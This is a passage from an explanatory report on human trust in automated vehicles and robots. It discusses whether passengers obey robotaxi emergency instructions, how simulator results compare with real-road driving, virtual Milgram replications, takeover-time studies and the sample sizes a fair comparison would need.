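With these numbers, always obeying is better than always refusing as long as the taxi is right more than five times in six. The best passengers would obey unless they saw or smelled a reason not to. Telling people to trust the taxi less could therefore cause deaths if it made them ignore good instructions as well as bad ones.

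A taxi company needs to know how many passengers follow a correct instruction and how many follow a wrong one. The Merced figures measure only the second, because the robot always led people the wrong way. If 59% of passengers followed a correct instruction to leave a burning taxi, the company's problem would be too little obedience rather than too much.

"Stay inside" may also be easier to obey than "get out", because it asks people to do nothing. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people often don't leave a building when the fire alarm sounds. In one of Holbrook's studies, according to UC Merced, over half of the participants delayed their evacuation because the robot had told them to stay. Human authorities have given similar instructions. Wagner writes that during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, public address announcements told people to return to their desks. If people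 resist a wrong "stay inside" less than a wrong "get out", a taxi should need better evidence before telling passengers to stay. But a taxi is much smaller than an office, and a passenger who smells smoke may want to get out immediately, whatever the taxi tells her. Experimenters could test this by giving both instructions in the same virtual taxi, with each sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

The cause of the emergency could also matter. A taxi that drives into a flood has made an obvious mistake during the emergency, the kind that did discourage people from complying in Georgia, so its passengers might ignore good advice about getting out. If a fire starts in someone's luggage, the taxi has done nothing wrong, and passengers who have had fifty uneventful rides may be inclined to believe whatever it tells them.

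### How firmly should a taxi speak?

Wagner proposes several principles for evacuation robots, two of which can conflict. One is that a robot should be authoritative, using emergency lights, forceful gestures and commands to get people moving. The other is that it should do no harm, and that having no robot is better than having one that may increase the risk. An authoritative manner makes people more likely to follow good directions, but presumably bad ones too, so whether a taxi should be commanding depends on how often its directions are right.

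A taxi company can't avoid the problem as easily as a building owner, who can decide not to install a robot, because the taxi's passengers have nobody else in the car to turn to. But the taxi doesn't have to give an order every time. In the 2023 version of the Merced set-up, the robot that switched itself off first announced, "There is an emergency, I will power down". A taxi could similarly report that it has stopped, which doors are unlocked and where it has detected smoke, and give orders only for dangers that passengers can't see. This would suit an adult who can assess the scene, but it might work badly for a child travelling alone or for the passengers who needed reassurance in the Loughborough study.

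It is also unclear what kind of voice the taxi should have. Holbrook recommends that designers avoid making robots too humanlike in some settings, because faces, voices and gestures that create a social connection may also increase risk. That fits the difference between the two Merced robots. However, in Scott-Sharoni's experiments with trivia and moral questions, the robotic voice had more influence than the humanlike one, so a company that chose a robotic voice to discourage blind obedience might encourage it instead.

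Some passengers will do the opposite of what the taxi tells them. A company's emergency plan depends on compliance wherever ignoring an instruction could kill a passenger, but the company can prevent some of these situations in advance. If the taxi can still move safely, it can leave the traffic lane before telling anyone to get out. It can unlock only the doors on the side away from traffic, provided that everyone inside can reach them. Locking all the doors would keep people from stepping into the road, but it would trap a passenger who smells smoke before the sensors detect it.

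## How far do simulator results carry over to the road?

Comparisons between conditions in a simulator probably carry over to the road better than absolute figures do. If drivers in a simulator respond faster to a spoken alert than to a light, drivers on a motorway probably do too, but their response times, or the share who respond at all, could be quite different. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) explain in *Transition to Manual* that a simulator has relative validity if an effect has the same direction or relative size as on the road, and absolute validity if the effect is equally large.

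Simulator results may not carry over to the road, mainly because people in a simulator know they can't be hurt. They may also leave the car alone because they trust the researchers to have made the situation safe, rather than because they trust the car. Neither reason for leaving the car alone applies on a real road.

But a simulator also makes it safer to overrule the car. *Embodied Design Improvisation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sirkin, Baltodano and colleagues, 2016) describes simulator sessions in which 12 design experts made requests to a car that refused to speed. Several eventually switched off the automation and broke the speed limit themselves, which they could do without risking a fine or a crash. So we can't correct simulator results just by assuming people are less obedient on the road.

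### Do people react before they remember it isn't real?

In an emergency, people may react before they remember that the danger is simulated. Researchers at Stanford based a 2016 experiment on this idea and called it the "trust fall", after the exercise in which a person falls backwards and relies on colleagues to catch her.

Forty-two people aged 18 to 74 went through five situations in a full-vehicle simulator, including a closed lane and a road without markings, to learn how capable the car was. The car handled most of these by itself for half the participants and needed more help for the rest. Then another vehicle cut in sharply ahead. The automation would avoid a collision, and the researchers had arranged the event so that participants couldn't hit the other vehicle whatever they did. The researchers counted leaving the controls alone as a sign of trust.

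Thirty of the 42 participants (71%) took evasive action. They included 17 of the 21 with the less capable car and 13 of the 21 with the more capable one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Afterwards, participants reported whether they had expected the car to handle the situation.

| | Took evasive action | Left the car alone |
|---|---|---|
| Had expected the car to handle it | 15 | 2 |
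| Had expected to have to take over | 15 | 10 |

The researchers argued that reactions reveal trust better than questionnaires do, because people may claim to trust a system and then act as if they don't. The top row supports them, since 15 of the 17 people who said they had expected the car to cope intervened anyway. But 10 of the 12 who left the car alone said they had expected to have to take over, so their inaction is hard to see as trust. They may have frozen or been too slow. Participants also gave their answers after the event, so what happened may have influenced what they said.

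Evasive action is ambiguous too, because drivers brake out of habit when someone cuts in. The experiment therefore suggests that people take a simulated danger seriously for a second or two, but it is weaker evidence of what they think of the car. Reflexes matter less in slower decisions, such as whether to overtake in fog or keep watching the road for an hour. Participants making those decisions have plenty of time to remember that nobody can get hurt.

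### Obedience when the victim isn't real

Virtual versions of Milgram's experiment are better evidence about slower decisions. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) had 34 people give up to 20 "electric shocks" to an obviously artificial, computer-generated woman. Twenty-three of them could see and hear her protest. The other 11 received only her typed answers, without protests.

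| | Saw and heard her (23) | Text only (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the last shock | 6 | 0 |
| Stopped or had wanted to | 12 | 1 |
| Typical wait before the shock when she first fell silent near the end | 23 s | 7 s |

Among participants who saw the virtual woman, the average heart rate rose from 70 beats per minute at rest to 78 by the end of the session. Eight of them repeated the question when she didn't answer, as if she might not have heard. They reacted to her even though they knew she wasn't real.

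Knowing that the situation wasn't real may have helped participants continue. Some said they could give the shocks only by repeatedly reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening. Slater and colleagues found the same pattern of responses as in Milgram's studies, but at a lower intensity. They excluded one person who had stopped after only five shocks, which slightly raised the measured level of obedience.

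In the 2018 version, participants tried to help the learner by stressing the right answer, but 34 of 40 (85%) still gave every shock. The experimenter used only the mildest of Milgram's prods and ended the session if a participant asked to quit, which should have made it easier to disobey. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues note that obedience tends to be higher in virtual versions than in the originals. So people in virtual reality still seem to care about the victim, but they seem to refuse less often than people in the original experiments.

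Doubt about the danger may have affected even Milgram's results. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant to compare participants who fully believed the shocks were painful with those who did not. In 18 of 23 variations, the full believers gave weaker shocks on average. If belief made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about one time in a hundred.

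However, Milgram asked about belief after the experiment, when anyone who had given the maximum shock had a good reason to say they had doubted the shocks were real. According to the British Psychological Society, the most common explanation in interviews with 46 such people, given by 72%, was that the learner had not really been harmed. In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, three researchers reply that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief, and that people who thought the shocks were fake would have had no reason to be so distressed. It is still unclear how much doubt contributed to obedience.

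If doubt does make people more obedient, more of them will sit still while a car drives into traffic in a simulator than on a real road. The effect could be larger than in Milgram's experiment, because a real driver fears for her own life as well as other people's.

### Taking over from a real Tesla

Eriksson and colleagues compared takeover requests in a simulator with requests on English motorways. Twenty-six people used a fixed-base simulator built around a Jaguar, and 12 others drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on the M40 and M42. A voice asked them to take back control or told them automation was available, with 30 to 45 seconds between messages. They were supposed to comply only when they felt it was safe.

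| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to take back control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Longest time to take back control | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |
| Median time to hand over control | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |

Drivers on the motorway responded to requests to take back control about a second and a half faster than drivers in the simulator. The sense of real risk may explain part of this, but the controls also differed. In the simulator, people had to find a button on a touchscreen, while in the Tesla they could push a stalk, brake or turn the wheel. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra training for insurance purposes and had used driver assistance before, unlike those in the simulator. Eriksson and colleagues argue from earlier research that the setting accounts for most of the gap, but they can't separate these causes with their own data.

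They also concluded that there was strong evidence for relative validity, because response times in the two settings had a correlation of 0.97. But they calculated this figure after sorting each set of times from shortest to longest. Two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly, even if they are as unrelated as the heights of twelve people and the prices of twelve houses. The correlation does suggest that response times were spread out similarly in both settings, with a few very slow responses. To test relative validity, the researchers would have had to vary something, such as the type of alert, and check whether it had a similar effect in both settings.

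If drivers do respond faster on the road, simulators overestimate takeover times. But simulators may also underestimate them, because participants usually expect a request to take over, as *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) notes of its own simulator experiments. The Tesla drivers expected requests too, so the motorway comparison can't show how fast a driver responds when they aren't expecting one.

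Researchers rarely compare simulators with real driving. Bu, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Portobello* that a review by Wynne and others found 21,312 English-language publications on driving simulation from 1977 to 2017, of which only 44 made this comparison. Only about half of the simulators in those comparisons were valid, and some were valid on one measure but not on others.

### Pretending on a real road

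Most simulators move little or not at all, which matters more in research on automation than in research on ordinary driving. A participant looking at a tablet can't see the road on the simulator's screens, so feeling the car slow down may be her only sign that it is braking. Zhang and colleagues warn that people who can't feel the car move may sense less urgency and make different decisions, and they call for road experiments.

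In Stanford's hidden-driver simulation, 35 people rode in a real car on a real road. A foam-board partition hid the driver, and the participant sat behind a dummy steering wheel fixed to the dashboard. A second researcher sat in the back, supposedly to monitor the automation. At the end of the ride, someone chatted with the participant while the driver slipped away in the car.

The consent form stated that a licensed driver would operate the vehicle at all times, but eight of the 35 participants believed the car had driven itself, according to IEEE Spectrum. The researchers hadn't intended this and began to suspect it only when they reviewed the videos. They compared the method to theatre, where an audience can become absorbed in a play without believing the scenery is real, and reported that their data looked the same whether or not people knew about the driver. With only eight people who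 believed the car drove itself, they could have missed a small or moderate difference.

This method shows how people feel about a car's behaviour in real traffic, but not whether they would overrule the car, because the steering wheel did nothing. People who knew about the driver may also have trusted the driver rather than the car.

Bu and colleagues ran the same experiment in a laboratory simulator and on the streets of Roosevelt Island in New York, with the same 32 people in both. On the street, participants sat in the passenger seat of a real car and wore a headset that added virtual pedestrians to live video of their surroundings. The car stopped at every crossing and, if a pedestrian was nearby, asked the participant by phone whether it was safe to go on. A researcher drove the car from behind a virtual partition shown in the headset, and participants knew this.

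Participants felt somewhat safer in the laboratory (4.6 out of 5, against 4.2 on the street), but their trust and anxiety did not differ reliably between the two settings. Fifteen waited properly at every crossing in both settings. In the first scenario with a crossing pedestrian, 11 people sent the car forward too early, and six of them hit the pedestrian. Four of those six were on the street, so the real surroundings did not obviously make people more careful.

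Fourteen people made different decisions in their second session, including six who had waited every time in the first but were less patient in the second. Half of the participants had started in the laboratory and half on the street, so some of this change probably came from practice. The trust ratings are also hard to interpret. One participant said after the street session, "I forgot to pretend that this was an AI driving the car".

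The experiment used a real street but not real pedestrians, so it tested the effect of realistic surroundings and not of danger. Test tracks also limit the danger, because the obstacles are soft and a safety driver is usually on board. But people don't always act even with realistic motion and a real windscreen. More than a quarter of the drivers in the Swedish test-track experiments hit the obstacle in front of them.

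### Does a questionnaire predict what people do?

Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *Want a Ride?*, used a car that actually drove itself. Twelve people sat behind the wheel on a university campus in Linz, Austria, and did tasks such as reading a newspaper or talking on the phone. Before the ride, they answered questions about how enthusiastic and worried they were about driverless vehicles, how safe they felt with them, and how strictly the law should regulate them. These attitudes did not predict whether they intervened or where they looked.

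Del Re and colleagues concluded that research without field tests may be unreliable. They could well be right, but this experiment is weak evidence. With 12 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the experiment would probably have missed a moderate link. Everyone looked ahead at some point, so it was impossible to calculate a correlation for that behaviour. The route also had no other vehicles.

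The experiment did not use a simulator. If attitudes don't predict behaviour, that counts against surveys and may favour simulators, which at least record what people do. The interventions also weren't equally justified. One participant braked for a pedestrian when the car would have slowed down by itself, and another steered the car away from an obstacle it was drifting towards. The researchers classed only the steering correction as necessary.

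### How many people would a fair comparison need?

Even in the simulator, small groups leave a lot of uncertainty about how people behave. In the Danish experiment, 2 of the 16 people who heard the car announce "two cars" braked, or 12.5%. To find the upper end of the 95% interval around this figure, we look for the braking rate *p* at which two or fewer people out of 16 would brake only 2.5% of the time:

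(1 − *p*)¹⁶ + 16*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁵ + 120*p*²(1 − *p*)¹⁴ = 0.025.

The three terms are the probabilities that nobody, one person or two people brake. Solving the equation gives an upper end of about 38%. The lower end, about 1.6%, is the rate at which two or more people would brake only 2.5% of the time. So the true share of people like these who would brake could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to more than a third.

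Now suppose that 12% of drivers would brake in a simulator and 25% on a road. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level, researchers would need roughly this many people in each setting:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.12)² ≈ 136.

The experiment would need 272 people in total. With only 16 in each setting, researchers would miss the difference more than four times out of five, even if drivers braked twice as often on the road. The Virginia test-track sessions lasted about three hours each, so the road half of the experiment alone would take about 400 hours. Researchers could save money by testing the same people in both settings, but the event wouldn't fully surprise them the second time.

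### Short drives, young drivers and new cars

A larger sample doesn't make results more applicable to the road if the participants are unlike most drivers. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024), a simulator study of how people resume driving after texting, tested mostly young college students on a straight, empty road. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), participants averaged only 3.6 years of driving experience. The researchers used their simulator data to ground a computer model "in real-world behavior". If a manufacturer used such a model to decide when a car should hand over control, any bias from the simulator or the sample would affect that decision.

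Some researchers recruit other groups. *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes an experiment in Toronto with older adults, some of whom had cognitive impairments. But each automated drive lasted only 12 minutes, and participants took scheduled breaks, partly to limit simulator sickness. The risk of sickness makes it hard to study the boredom of a three-hour journey in a simulator.

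Short experiments also test people while the car is still new to them. In the Iowa simulator, Schwarz and colleagues found that some of their 20 participants were comfortable from the start, some became comfortable and then levelled off, and some were still growing more comfortable during the second half-hour drive. In a ten-minute experiment, people in this last group would seem warier than they would soon become.

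Novelty probably makes people watch the road more closely. The month-long Autopilot study suggests that a single session is likely to overstate how well drivers supervise the car. The effect of experience on obedience to a car's announcements is harder to predict, because drivers might stop checking them if they are usually right or start ignoring them if they are often wrong.

### Which experiments would settle the matter?

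Researchers can't ethically put people in real danger, so no single study design removes every doubt about how far simulator results carry over to the road. But each design can answer a different part of the question, and researchers have already tried several.

| Design | What it would show | Tried by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Same people and same events in a simulator and on a road | Whether the setting changes decisions | Yes, with 32 people and virtual pedestrians |
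| Surprise event in a moving car with working controls | Whether people intervene when they can feel the car move | Yes, on test tracks in Virginia and Sweden |
| Weeks of ordinary driving in a car with recording equipment | How behaviour changes with experience | Yes, but without staged errors |
| Simulator and road groups of well over 100 people each | Whether the rate of intervention differs | Apparently not |
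| False announcements in a car people have used for weeks | Whether drivers believe a familiar car when it is wrong | Apparently not |

Researchers would probably learn the most about obedience from the last design, and it need not be dangerous. Drivers could agree in advance that their car would occasionally announce something false over three months, without knowing when. For example, the car might announce that the junction was clear while it waited at a red light with traffic crossing in front of it. Cameras would record whether the driver looked up, moved a foot towards the brake or kept reading a message. Drivers would probably listen closely for the first few days, so the researchers should wait several weeks before the first false announcement.
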